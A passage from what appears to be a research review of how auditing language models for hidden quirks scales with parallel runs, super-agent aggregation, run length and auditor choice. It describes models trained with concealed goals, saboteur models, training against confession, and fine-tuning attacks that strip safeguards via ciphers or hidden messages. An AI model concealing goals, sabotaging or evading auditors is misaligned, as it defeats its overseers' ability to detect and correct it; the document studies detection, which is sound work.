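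All of AuditBench's runs use Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor, so they can't show whether these results carry over to auditing. Experimenters could test this by comparing identical auditors, auditors with different tools, and different auditor models, with the same number of runs per target. They would also need to match the cost of the runs and report coverage for each target, because a mixture could improve the average while missing the hardest quirks.

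## Combining the reports of several auditors

Ten parallel audits can produce ten different diagnoses. Anthropic combined them with a super-agent, which reads the reports of several investigator runs, may investigate further, and gives one final answer. In July 2025, this raised the success rate in the reward-model game from 13% to 42%. The gain is large, but 42% is still below the roughly 75% chance that at least one of ten independent reports would be correct.

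### How a super-agent works

The developer starts several investigator agents on the same target with the same instructions and tools, but the agents don't see each other's work. When they have all finished, a program puts their final reports into the prompt of one more agent, the final auditor. The final auditor may question the target or use other tools itself before submitting a single answer, which is the only one the experimenters grade.

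According to Boyer, Anthropic's super-agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, adapted the design to a different kind of audit and also used ten reports.

Egler and colleagues published their instructions to the final auditor. It has to read the full transcripts and conclusions of all ten audits, then investigate further. If the earlier auditors disagree about how dangerous the target is, it has to gather enough evidence to justify its own verdict, and it is never instructed to count votes.

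The design costs more than ten single audits, and it is slower because the final auditor can't start until the slowest run has finished.

### The gap between 42% and 75%

A report picked at random from the ten would be correct 13% of the time, while a perfect judge would find a correct one 75% of the time. The super-agent was correct 42% of the time, which is a little under half of the possible improvement over picking at random. A perfect judge would need only about four runs to do as well.

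Chance may explain part of the gap. If the true success rate of a single run were 5.3% instead of 13%, at least one of ten runs would succeed 42% of the time, and the super-agent would have missed none of those successes. A true rate that low is possible if the 13% was measured over about 30 runs, but very unlikely if it was measured over 100.

Correlation between runs is another possible explanation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses the same correction for correlated auditors as *UpSkill*. With a correlation of 0.17, this correction would reduce ten runs to the equivalent of about four. But the 13% already reflects the copies' shared habits, so the correction applies only if the July runs also relied on the same randomly generated evidence.

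The likelier cause is that the super-agent overlooked correct reports. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, the number of correct reports among the ten varies as follows:

| Correct reports among ten | How often |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| One | 37% |
| Two or more | 38% |

A final auditor that accepted an explanation only when two reports supported it would succeed 38% of the time, close to the super-agent's actual 42%. Modest distrust of explanations found in only one report would be enough to produce the gap, though this doesn't prove that the super-agent worked that way.

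A final auditor with a search tool should be able to confirm a correct report easily in this game, because it can look up the synthetic documents. However, the decisive evidence may be in a report with the wrong conclusion. The 781-turn run described earlier found the fictional Oxford study but then blamed a campaign of fabrication. A final auditor that relies on the report's conclusion could miss such evidence. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues saw single agents fail in a similar way when they had good evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis from it.

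If all of the super-agent's wins came from correct reports, it identified a correct report in 56% of the cases that had one. The true share may be lower, because a final auditor that investigates further can also win when all ten reports are wrong. For the same reason, coverage is a strict upper limit only for a final auditor that just reads the reports.

### When the correct answer is outvoted

A majority vote would be useless in the reward-model game, because at a 13% success rate, six or more of ten reports would be correct less than 0.1% of the time. Choosing the most common explanation would work better, but only if the wrong reports disagree with one another.

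The problem also arises with questions that models usually get right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models each answered 150 questions 16 times. The most common answer was correct in 78.4% of cases, while at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 87.7%. A perfect judge choosing among the 16 answers could therefore have fixed 43% of the majority vote's errors, and the rest required new answers.

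Models often make mistakes when choosing among answers. In *PoTRE* (2026), a model read the answers and reasoning of several agents and gave a final answer. When a correct answer had been outvoted, the model recovered it in only 22–41% of cases.

Checking the points of disagreement seems to work better. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a system that finds where the agents' reasoning diverges and compares the evidence at those points. On school math problems where the correct answer was outvoted, the system chose it 65% of the time, compared with 35% for a model that solved the problem again from scratch. A final auditor might also do better by testing the claims on which the reports differ than by starting a new audit. The comparison is imperfect because testing a claim about a target may take many conversations, whereas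 a mathematical step can be checked on the page.

Favoring the minority as a rule would be a mistake, because when three agents split two to one on 686 questions in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the lone agent was right only 25.5% of the time. A final auditor needs to weigh both the evidence and the number of reports that agree. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found that combining an answer's frequency with a judge's ranking beat majority voting on the same sets of eight candidate answers.

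How much a better judge helps depends on the evidence in the reports. *DeepFact* (2026) describes agents that checked factual claims and then judged between their own verdicts and another agent's. The combined verdicts were more accurate than the other agent's alone, but a stronger agent reviewing a weaker one did about as well as a weaker agent reviewing a stronger one. The researchers concluded that the available evidence limited accuracy more than skill in judging it did. In the reward-model game, judgment seems to have been a larger part of the problem, since a correct report was probably available in most cases.

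Developers could also train the final auditor instead of only giving it instructions. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to combine several solutions into one. Auditing games would suit this training because the experimenters know the correct answer.

### A test with harmless controls

Unlike the July game, Egler and colleagues' experiment included harmless targets, so it can show whether a super-agent raises more false alarms. They audited customers' fine-tuning jobs using the risk-score design described earlier. A malicious customer can use such a job to remove the model's safeguards, sometimes with training examples that look harmless individually.

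The experiment used eight harmful fine-tuning jobs, based on published attacks, and five harmless ones. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual training examples and send the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran 20 single audits of each job and compared them with super-agents that had the same two tools. The detection rate is the share of audits of harmful jobs that scored at or above the threshold.

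| False positive rate | Single agent | Super-agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

The gain is largest at the strictest threshold because single audits of harmless jobs occasionally produce very high scores. To get no false positives, the experimenter has to set the threshold above the highest of 100 harmless scores, so one mistaken audit can push it above the scores of many harmful jobs. A final auditor that sees one report with a high score and nine with low scores can investigate the discrepancy. At a 5% false positive rate, the experimenter can ignore the five highest harmless scores, so correcting them matters less.

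A small change in a strict threshold can greatly change the detection rate. When a single agent had all the tools, a threshold of 9 caught 56.2% of the harmful audits with a 1% false positive rate. Eliminating the remaining false positive required a threshold of 10, which lowered the detection rate to 6.2%.

Apart from these extreme scores, the super-agent improved the ranking of jobs only moderately. The chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful job scores above a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one, counting ties as half, rose from 0.788 to 0.843.

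The super-agent seems to have done more than pick out reports that already scored high enough. At the threshold with no false positives, a single agent detected 5.6% of harmful jobs. At that rate, even if all the jobs were equally hard, at least one of ten independent audits would reach the threshold only 44% of the time, slightly less than the super-agent's 49.4%. The difference could be chance, since the 5.6% is based on only nine detections in 160 audits. Still, it is consistent with a final auditor combining several moderately worrying reports or finding conclusive new evidence.

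Giving a single agent better tools helped about as much as using the super-agent. A single agent that could also run a set of harmful requests, adapted to the suspected attack, detected 45.3% with no false positives and 57.6% at a 5% false-positive rate. A single agent with all the tools detected 56.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 50.7% for the super-agent. Egler and colleagues did not give the super-agent these extra tools, so it is unclear whether combining the two improvements would help more than either alone.

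A single audit with the two basic tools cost about $1, so the super-agent cost at least $10. The average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a provider might be able to afford ten audits, although adding a tool to one agent may be better value.

The zero in the table's first row is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the experimenters chose the threshold after seeing the scores and had only five harmless jobs. If audits of the same job tend to agree, the evidence is closer to five observations than to 100, and zero false alarms in five observations is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%.

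### How false alarms grow with the number of runs

The simplest way to combine audits is to flag a target if any run flags it. If each run flags a harmless target with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each run has a 1% chance of a false alarm (f = 1%), ten independent runs produce at least one 9.6% of the time. A provider with 1,000 harmless jobs would then have to review about 96 of them, instead of about 10 with a single run.

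Requiring alarms from more than one run reduces this problem. The table applies several rules to ten audits, using the single agent's alarm rates of 20.3% for harmful jobs and 1% for harmless ones. It assumes that runs are independent and that all jobs of the same kind are equally hard.

| Rule | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One audit only | 20% | 1% |
| Any of ten | 90% | 9.6% |
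| At least two of ten | 63% | 0.4% |
| At least six of ten | 0.7% | Practically none |

Under these assumptions, flagging a job when two audits agree catches three times as many harmful jobs as a single audit and raises fewer false alarms. It would also outperform the super-agent. Requiring a strict majority catches almost no harmful jobs, because most single audits miss the problem.

Real jobs are not equally hard, so the first column of percentages is too optimistic for the any-run and two-run rules. In the extreme case where audits always catch some harmful jobs and never catch others, every rule in the table catches 20%. False alarms also cluster. If one of five harmless jobs caused all the false alarms, each audit of that job would raise one 5% of the time. At least one of ten audits would then flag that job 40% of the time, which averages to 8% across the five jobs.

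A developer can keep the any-run rule and set a stricter threshold for each run. For ten runs to have a combined false positive rate of at most 1%, each run would need a rate of about 0.1%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 audits of harmless models with no false alarms.

Egler and colleagues ran 20 single audits of each job, which is enough to roughly compare these rules by repeatedly drawing ten of the 20 scores and seeing how often each rule flags the job. The comparison would show how much of the super-agent's gain a simple count could match without a final auditor.

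### Which rules experimenters have tried

The any-run rule has worked well in a related task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes five language models that looked for faults in the tests researchers use to evaluate AI agents. The best model found 13 of 24 known faults, and the five together found 20. The audit of 50 tasks cost under $15. But a combined list also includes every model's false positives, so someone has to check more claims.

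In Anthropic's sabotage game, Treutlein and colleagues found that average scores, like the automated summaries, exposed only one of the three saboteurs, probably because clear cases of sabotage were too rare to raise the average much. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is only about 2.08.

How clearly the average scores exposed the saboteurs also depended on the models used for comparison. The two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less. The automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if they had been compared with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who uses average scores therefore needs harmless controls that resemble the model under audit.

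The human auditor read the highest-scoring conversations and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. This method is as sensitive as the any-run rule but also checks each alarm, and an agent could do the same.

| Rule | Evidence from audits |
|---|---|
| Any run | *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*: five models found 20 of 24 faults, against 13 for the best one |
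| Majority vote | No result from the auditing games described here |
| Average score | Treutlein and colleagues: exposed one of three saboteurs |
| Final agent | Anthropic: success rose from 13% to 42%; Egler and colleagues: detection rose from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false positives |
| Human reviewer | Treutlein and colleagues: classified all five models correctly |

We can't rank the rules from these results, because the tasks differ. Only the sabotage game was used to compare several rules on the same material, and it involved one human auditor and five models.

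### Correcting fixation or repeating shared errors

Anthropic introduced the super-agent because single agents fixated on early hypotheses. The super-agent starts without a favored hypothesis and compares several explanations. It can also connect findings that no single run put together, such as one agent's list of odd recipes and another's discovery of a document about reward models.

Egler and colleagues also warned that aggregation could "amplify poor reasoning". Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes. According to DAIR.AI, auditors in the failed runs of the July game often ignored the pretraining data. If seven auditors examine only the later stages of training and agree that the target has a commercial bias, the final auditor may accept their conclusion and reject the one report that drew on the pretraining data.

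Agreement among language models used as judges can be misleading because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and on similar questions. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous verdict from ten judges was worth about as much as 3.5 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

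Using a different model as the final auditor might therefore help, but it would not remove all the shared errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same point with a theoretical model in which some faults escape every reviewer built on the same components. Another such reviewer cannot catch those faults, even if it reads all the earlier reports. They recommend adding a check that doesn't rely on a language model. In the reward-model game, this could be an exact-text search of all the training data for terms in the reports.

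Combining reports has helped on average so far, with the super-agent beating the single agent in the July game and at all three thresholds in the fine-tuning experiment. But the super-agent could still do worse on targets that lead most auditors to the same wrong explanation. AuditBench's Petri transcripts distracted agents from quirks they would otherwise have found, which suggests that this is a real possibility. A developer can reduce the risk by having the final auditor test each distinct explanation before seeing how many reports support it.

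## Giving each auditor more time or a stronger model

A developer could let each auditor work longer or replace its language model, rather than add more copies of the same auditor as parallel runs and super-agents do. Most auditing games hold working time and the model fixed, so there is much less evidence on these changes than on tools.

### How long one run lasts

Experimenters measure the length of a run in hours, turns or tokens, so their experiments are hard to compare. Boyer says the July 2025 runs took three to eight hours, depending on the agent's use of tools. If a slow tool accounts for the extra time, an eight-hour run may contain no more reasoning than a three-hour one. In Egler and colleagues' fine-tuning audits, a typical run took 20 to 24 turns and several minutes. AuditBench's agent has to finish after writing 25,000 tokens.

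The rules for ending a run also differ. The fine-tuning auditor stops when it decides it has enough evidence, so it may stop too early. Egler and colleagues suggest that encouraging it to continue and giving it a better memory might improve its results. AuditBench's software instead keeps prompting the agent to continue until it reaches the limit, so an agent that finds the quirk early has plenty of time to reject it. Sheshadri and colleagues give the agent a research log and a running list of candidate quirks, which should help it keep a correct early idea until the end.

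AuditBench doesn't show how much the token limit matters, because Sheshadri and colleagues used only Claude Haiku 4.5 and one limit. Experimenters could measure the success rate at several lengths with a single set of runs. They could copy each run after 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, ask the copy for its ten predictions, and let the original continue.

### A test with three time limits

In September 2026, researchers varied the time limit, but on a task with no planted quirk. Another group had discovered a message board that a swarm of OpenAI's agents was using on an obscure German wiki, and had published its findings and the site's logs. The researchers removed that group's annotations from the logs, then gave the logs to agents running on twelve models. Each agent had 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to work out what had happened and why, and to write a report of up to 3,000 words.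 The researchers ran each model three times at each time limit.

The researchers extracted 40 findings from the human report as an answer key, then dropped two after checking which ones an agent could discover from the logs. A language model rated from 0 to 1 how well each AI report covered each remaining finding. The researchers converted each rating s to max(2s − 1, 0), so a rating of 0.5 became 0 and a rating of 0.8 became 0.6. Coverage made up 70% of the final score, and the quality of the report's opening summary the other 30%.

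The grader was within 0.1 of the researchers' rating on 26 of the 30 ratings checked. However, the researchers had seen the grader's ratings before settling on theirs, so this is weak evidence that the grader was accurate.

More time generally helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with 10 minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours. The score rose by 9.8 points each time, but the gain per extra minute fell from about 0.5 points to 0.1.

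Two other models, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. Each condition had only three runs, so this could be chance. It could also be that agents are worse at choosing what to report when they have more material.

These scores don't translate directly into success rates, because an agent investigating logs earns partial credit for each finding, while an agent in an auditing game either identifies the quirk or fails. Extra time might also help more in an audit, since an auditor can keep questioning the target, while the log investigator has a fixed set of evidence. The human report is also an imperfect answer key, because an agent gets no credit for a correct finding that the human investigators missed.

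### Which model does the auditing

Among the auditor models in the log experiment, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score at 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 45.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 45.4%. GPT-6 Astra belongs to a later generation than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored only 38.4%.

The word limit explains part of Astra's low score. When asked for a longer report of 5,000 words, Astra covered 6 percentage points more of the findings, twice the next-largest improvement. It had found more than it included in the shorter report. In a real audit, a developer who reads only the auditor's final report would also miss any findings left out of it.

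The ranking is less certain because the models ran in different software. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, and the others in a simpler program. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more and scored lower at the two longer limits when it ran in the simpler program instead of Codex. Gemini might therefore have done better with software designed for it.

OpenAI's models were also much less likely than the others to conclude that the swarm came from an AI company. To test whether they were favoring their own developer, the researchers changed the names and network addresses in the logs so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. OpenAI's models still scored poorly on this question, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias toward a model's own developer. GPT-5.6 Sol did score somewhat higher with the altered logs, at 24% against 15%. If a family of models tends to overlook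 a hypothesis, switching to another family may help more than giving the same auditor extra time.

Egler and colleagues compared models available in 2025 as auditors of their fine-tuning jobs, giving each the same two basic tools as their super-agent. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of harmful jobs and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, did worse than both.

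The 3.7-point gap between Sonnet 4 and o3 is too small to rank them. Each rate comes from 160 audits of harmful jobs, so the gap has a standard error of about 4.3 points even if the audits were independent.

The three auditors differed more clearly in how they assigned risk scores. Sonnet 4 was the best at getting harmful models to misbehave and gave them the highest scores, but it also gave high scores to more harmless models. Qwen gave the harmless models appropriately low scores but failed to expose the harmful ones, and o3 was in between. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a benign model, or talk it out of its safeguards. A developer who switches to a stronger auditor should therefore remeasure the false positive rate and adjust the threshold.

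To find some flaws, an auditor needs a specific ability. In one of the attacks, the customer trains the model to answer harmful requests written in a substitution cipher. Sonnet 4 worked out the cipher from three training examples and sent an encoded request for dangerous instructions. The fine-tuned model complied in cipher, while the original model couldn't understand the request. An auditor that can't learn a cipher from examples would probably fail however many turns it had. Sonnet 4 struggled more with another attack, which hides the message in the last word of each line of a poem.

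A stronger model can also be unusable as an auditor. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with ciphers or material about weapons. In the log experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request, so the researchers had to leave it out. All three of Opus 5's two-hour runs switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 partway through, so its score doesn't measure what Opus 5 would achieve alone. A developer may be able to audit with an internal version of its model that doesn't refuse, but outside auditors usually can't.

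The evidence on stronger auditors is therefore incomplete. The fine-tuning comparison used old models to look for known flaws, and the log comparison used 2026 models but had no planted flaw. Running AuditBench with several current models, keeping its tools and token limit fixed, would fill much of this gap.

### One long run or several short ones

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between letting one auditor continue and starting again. Let F(t) be the chance that a run has found the quirk by time t. One run of length T succeeds with probability F(T). If the developer divides the same time among k independent runs, coverage is

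1 − (1 − F(T/k))ᵏ.

If an agent that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next minute, F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of success. Both plans then succeed with probability 1 − e^(−λT), so dividing the time makes no difference. Restarts are better if an agent's chance of success per minute falls during a run, and longer runs are better if it rises.

Restarts may help because agents can fixate on early hypotheses, and because Bricken and colleagues' agent had trouble keeping track of its work over long investigations. But an agent also needs time to collect odd behaviors before it can explain them, and following a promising lead may take many steps. In the 781-turn run, the agent moved away from a nearly correct explanation it had reached early, but it found many more behaviors in a late search. The best length may therefore be shorter for finding the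 root cause than for listing all the behaviors that result from it.

To see how these effects combine, suppose an agent needs half an hour of groundwork and then has a 10% chance of finding the quirk in each further half hour. The last column adds fixation by assuming half of all runs settle on a wrong idea and never recover.

| Use of eight hours | Coverage without fixation | Coverage with fixation |
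|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour run | 79% | 40% |
| Two four-hour runs | 77% | 45% |
| Four two-hour runs | 72% | 44% |
| Eight one-hour runs | 57% | 34% |

One long run is best if the agent doesn't fixate, because it does the groundwork only once. If it does fixate, two or four runs are better, but eight waste too much time on groundwork. Two runs lose their advantage over one if the final auditor overlooks the correct report in more than about one in eight of the cases where there is one. The July super-agent seems to have overlooked a much larger share.

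Equal time also doesn't mean equal cost. At every turn, the model has to process the whole conversation so far. If each turn adds c tokens, a run of n turns processes about

c × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. One run of 240 turns processes about 28,900c tokens, while ten runs of 24 turns process 3,000c between them. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill for both plans, but the long run still has almost ten times as much to process. The software can shorten the conversation by summarizing its older parts, at the risk of losing a clue that seemed unimportant at the time.

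The July experiment doesn't settle the question, because it compared the super-agent with a single run of ordinary length. A fairer comparison would give one agent the same total budget as the super-agent. If the budget were matched by working time, that agent would run for more than ten times as long as an ordinary run, or at least 30 to 80 hours by Boyer's figures. It would have to succeed more than 42% of the time to beat the super-agent.

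Some evidence comes from programming. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat a team of parallel agents at equal cost on randomly chosen tasks. They also took code that one agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and compared continuing its session with starting a new session every three hours. The new sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, but ended clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the old session had spent its first hour on the one open item in its notes, while the new sessions read similar notes and then tested the program more broadly.

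The new sessions started with the earlier code, so they didn't have to repeat the groundwork. An auditor could restart similarly, with an empty conversation and a file of the target's odd replies. If the file left out the previous auditor's hypotheses, the new auditor would be less likely to fixate on the same idea.

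## Judging whether success rises smoothly or in steps

For a developer who has already paid for some auditing, the benefit of another run, hour or tool depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to auditing resources. Most auditing experiments have measured too few points to draw that curve.

### Three possible shapes

Let x be the amount of effort and S(x) the success rate. If returns diminish from the start, a simple curve is

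S(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx)),

where a is the highest success rate this kind of effort can reach and b sets how quickly the curve approaches it. On an S-curve, gains grow at first and shrink later:

S(x) = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c))).

This curve is steepest at x = c. A step curve stays at one success rate until effort reaches a threshold, then jumps to a higher one.

A steep S-curve looks like a step if no measurement falls inside the steep part. Experimenters can therefore show that success jumps somewhere between two levels of effort, but not that it does so in a single step.

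Success rates measured at only two levels can fit a diminishing-returns curve, a step or an S-curve. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues measured 13% for a single agent and 42% for a super-agent with ten reports. A diminishing-returns curve through both points gives 36% at five reports. A step gives either 13% or 42% there, depending on the threshold, and an S-curve can give anything in between. Testing the super-agent with five reports would help rule out only some of these possibilities. With 5% significance and 80% power, it takes about 50 trials at each level to distinguish 36% from 13%, and about 1,000 to distinguish 36% from 42%. Even a third level would not establish the shape, because an S-curve has three adjustable parameters and can fit most sets of three rising points.

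### How many levels experimenters have tested

The best-measured curve for combining several agents' work comes from a different auditing task. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one to six agents to look for glitches in virtual worlds. The table includes both this study and the experiments on language models.

| Kind of effort | Levels tested | Shapes the results allow |
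|---|---|---|
| Tools | 13 configurations in AuditBench, with no natural order | No curve, only separate comparisons |
| Parallel runs | 1 to 16 in AuditBench, calculated from 16 recorded runs | Diminishing returns in average coverage |
| Aggregation | One audit or ten reports in the July game and the fine-tuning audits; one to six explorers in 3D worlds | Any rising shape for audits of language models; diminishing returns overall in 3D worlds |
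| Time | One token limit in AuditBench; three time limits for agents investigating logs | Any shape for audits; in the log task, smaller gains per minute or a decline |
| Auditor model | One in AuditBench, three in the fine-tuning audits, seven in 3D worlds | No curve, because models have no common unit |

Sheshadri and colleagues varied some tool settings in small increments, testing nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering SAE features and 15 for filtering the logit lens on 12 of their targets. The filters worked best at a middle setting, since a loose filter let in noise and a strict one discarded useful clues. Stronger steering produced more evidence but less coherent replies, so the researchers again chose a middle value.

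However, they scored these settings on the tool's output, not on the agent's success. The honesty steering they tuned this way lowered the agent's success rate by 13 points. A curve of evidence quality therefore can't replace a curve of audit success, which may fall as well as rise.

Auditor models are hard to order along a single axis. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra at investigating logs, but in the 3D worlds Astra found 42.3% of the glitches by itself and Opus 5 found 28.2%. Ordering them by price doesn't work either, because Gemini 3.8 Flash found more glitches than Opus 5 (32.4%) at a little over half the cost.

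Audit results also depend on the target. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, acting as auditors, produced very different estimates of how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful requests. Giving auditors extra resources, such as transcripts of the target, had no consistent effect across pairs of auditor and target. The researchers recommend trying several auditor models in a pilot before a full study.

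### One to six explorers in a 3D world

Each of the 213 tasks in Yang and colleagues' experiment has one hidden glitch, such as a floating object, a wall the player can walk through, or a lamp that changes color while nobody is looking. Small models explore the world separately, with 40 actions each. A larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, then reviews their recordings without acting in the world itself and reports up to three glitches.

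The success rate rose from 35.8% with one explorer to 55.9% with six, while the cost per task rose from $0.19 to $0.69. Without any explorers the reviewer would have nothing to examine, so the first one adds almost 36 points. The next five add an average of 4 points each, so returns diminish overall. No explorer after the first can add more than about 20 points unless the success rate falls somewhere between one and six explorers.

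The shape between two and six explorers is less certain. For the smaller numbers, Yang and colleagues reviewed non-overlapping groups drawn from the same six explorations, which gives three groups of two but only one group of four or five. With 213 tasks, a success rate of 55.9% has a standard error of 3.4 points, nearly as large as the average gain from adding an explorer. Comparisons are somewhat more precise than this suggests because every number of explorers was tested on the same tasks, but a small bend in the curve could still be noise.

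The data show that the explorers' results were far from independent draws on equally hard tasks. To expose a glitch, an explorer may have to do something specific, such as walk into a wall or look away and back. One explorer did what was needed for 65.7% of the glitches. The coverage formula predicts 99.8% for six explorers, but they reached only 88.3%, about what it predicts for two, so some glitches were evidently much harder to reach than others.

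Yang and colleagues divide a successful audit into three parts:

P(success) = P(explore) × P(trigger, given explore) × P(recognize, given trigger).

An explorer has to bring the glitch into view and trigger it, and then a model has to recognize it. Adding explorers mainly makes the first two steps more likely to succeed. The explorers brought 87.5% of the glitches that change over time into view, yet the reviewer found only 22.5% of them. A seventh explorer could do little to help the reviewer find more, but a reviewer better at noticing changes might help a great deal.

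This also shows how a threshold can appear without any sudden improvement. If recognition is close to zero, better exploration barely changes the success rate. Once recognition improves, the same gain in exploration raises the success rate noticeably.

The exact numbers probably don't carry over to alignment audits. The explorers received a hint about the type of glitch, and glitches such as a floating chair aren't disguised. A target model trained to hide its quirk may succeed against every auditor that talks to it.

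### Why averages rise smoothly

Average coverage always shows diminishing returns when runs on the same target are independent. If a target's quirk has a chance p of being found in each run, run k + 1 adds

p(1 − p)ᵏ

to its coverage. This amount shrinks with every run, or is zero from the second run onward if p is 0 or 1. Averaging over any mixture of targets preserves the pattern. A smooth coverage curve therefore follows from the arithmetic, and it says nothing about whether a better tool would produce a jump.

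How a developer combines reports can change the shape of the curve relating success rate to number of runs. Suppose each run succeeds 13% of the time and a final auditor accepts an explanation only if two reports support it. The second run adds 1.7 percentage points to the success rate and the eighth adds 5.1, after which the gains shrink, producing an S-curve. A developer who tried three runs would see a success rate below 5% and might give up while additional runs were still becoming more useful.

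Averaging over targets can also hide real jumps. If a new tool takes the agent from never succeeding to always succeeding on one of AuditBench's 56 targets, the average rises by only 1.8 percentage points, which is about one standard error even if all 896 runs are independent. If each new tool let the agent fully solve a few more targets, the average would rise gradually.

Experiments on training language models show the same effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting point, then tested them on adding longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, models that had learned to add long numbers and models that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but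 the mean rose gradually because the share of successful models did.

There was also a threshold for success, at a smaller model size than the visible jump. For example, no model with fewer than three layers succeeded, while some with three layers did, though most still failed.

A threshold like this would matter in auditing. If a new tool raises the chance of success on a hard target from 0% to 2%, a test with single runs would barely show the improvement. But 100 independent runs with the new tool would have an 87% chance of finding the quirk at least once, while 100 runs with the old tool would never find it.

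### The case for jumps

The best evidence that success rises in steps is that it can depend on one piece of information. In the reward-model game, an SAE led agents to the root cause only when the SAE's training data included the synthetic documents. Spending more hours reading the features of an SAE trained without those documents would probably not have helped.

Some targets also remain hard to audit with a wide range of tools. On AuditBench's transcript-trained targets with the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none gave a gain clearly larger than chance. If a future tool solves these targets, the success curve will have been flat for a long time before it rises.

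But an agent can have the right tool and use it badly, so access to decisive information can leave its success rate well short of 100%. For document-trained targets, scaffolded text completion reliably brings out certain quirks. With the unscaffolded version, which can draw out the same text, the agent found those quirks in only about 15% of runs. With the SAE that pointed to AI regulation, the agent won 8 times out of 16.

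Fabien Roger's guess that methods score near 0% or near 100% on each target is easy to test with AuditBench's existing results. One can count each tool's wins out of 16 on every target and plot how often each count occurs. If Roger is right, the counts will cluster near 0 and 16. If every target had a 50% success rate, about 98% of them would have between 4 and 12 wins. Zhao and colleagues checked for such clusters with Hartigan's dip test, a standard statistical test that measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The same test would work with audits, although 56 targets may be too few to detect a small second cluster.

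Such clusters would show that a tool either works on a target or doesn't. To learn whether success jumps with *effort*, an experimenter also has to test the same targets at several levels of effort.

### How scoring creates and hides jumps

AI researchers have argued for years about a similar question, whether large language models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed many of these jumps to how researchers score answers.

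Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently. If the answer counts only when every token is right, accuracy is

qᴸ.

For a five-token answer, raising the chance that each token is correct from 50% to 90% raises the chance that the whole answer is correct from 3% to 59%. The average number of wrong tokens falls linearly from 2.5 to 0.5. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of errors, the apparent jumps disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

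A small test can also make a smooth rise look like a jump. The smaller GPT-3 models seemed unable to do some sums, but tests with more questions showed that they occasionally succeeded. In an auditing game, an agent with a 3% success rate fails all 16 of its runs about 61% of the time, so an improvement from 3% to 30% can easily look like a change from impossible to possible.

The rule for an audit win can distort the curve in either direction. Suppose a flaw has five parts and an agent finds each independently with the same probability:

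| Chance of finding each part | Average number found | Win requires all five | Win requires any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% | Nearly 100% |

The agent improves by the same amount from row to row, but its success rate rises sharply near the end under the demanding rule and gains most at the start under the lenient one. The standard for human teams in the reward-model game was closer to the demanding rule, while AuditBench's standard, which allows ten guesses, is closer to the lenient one.

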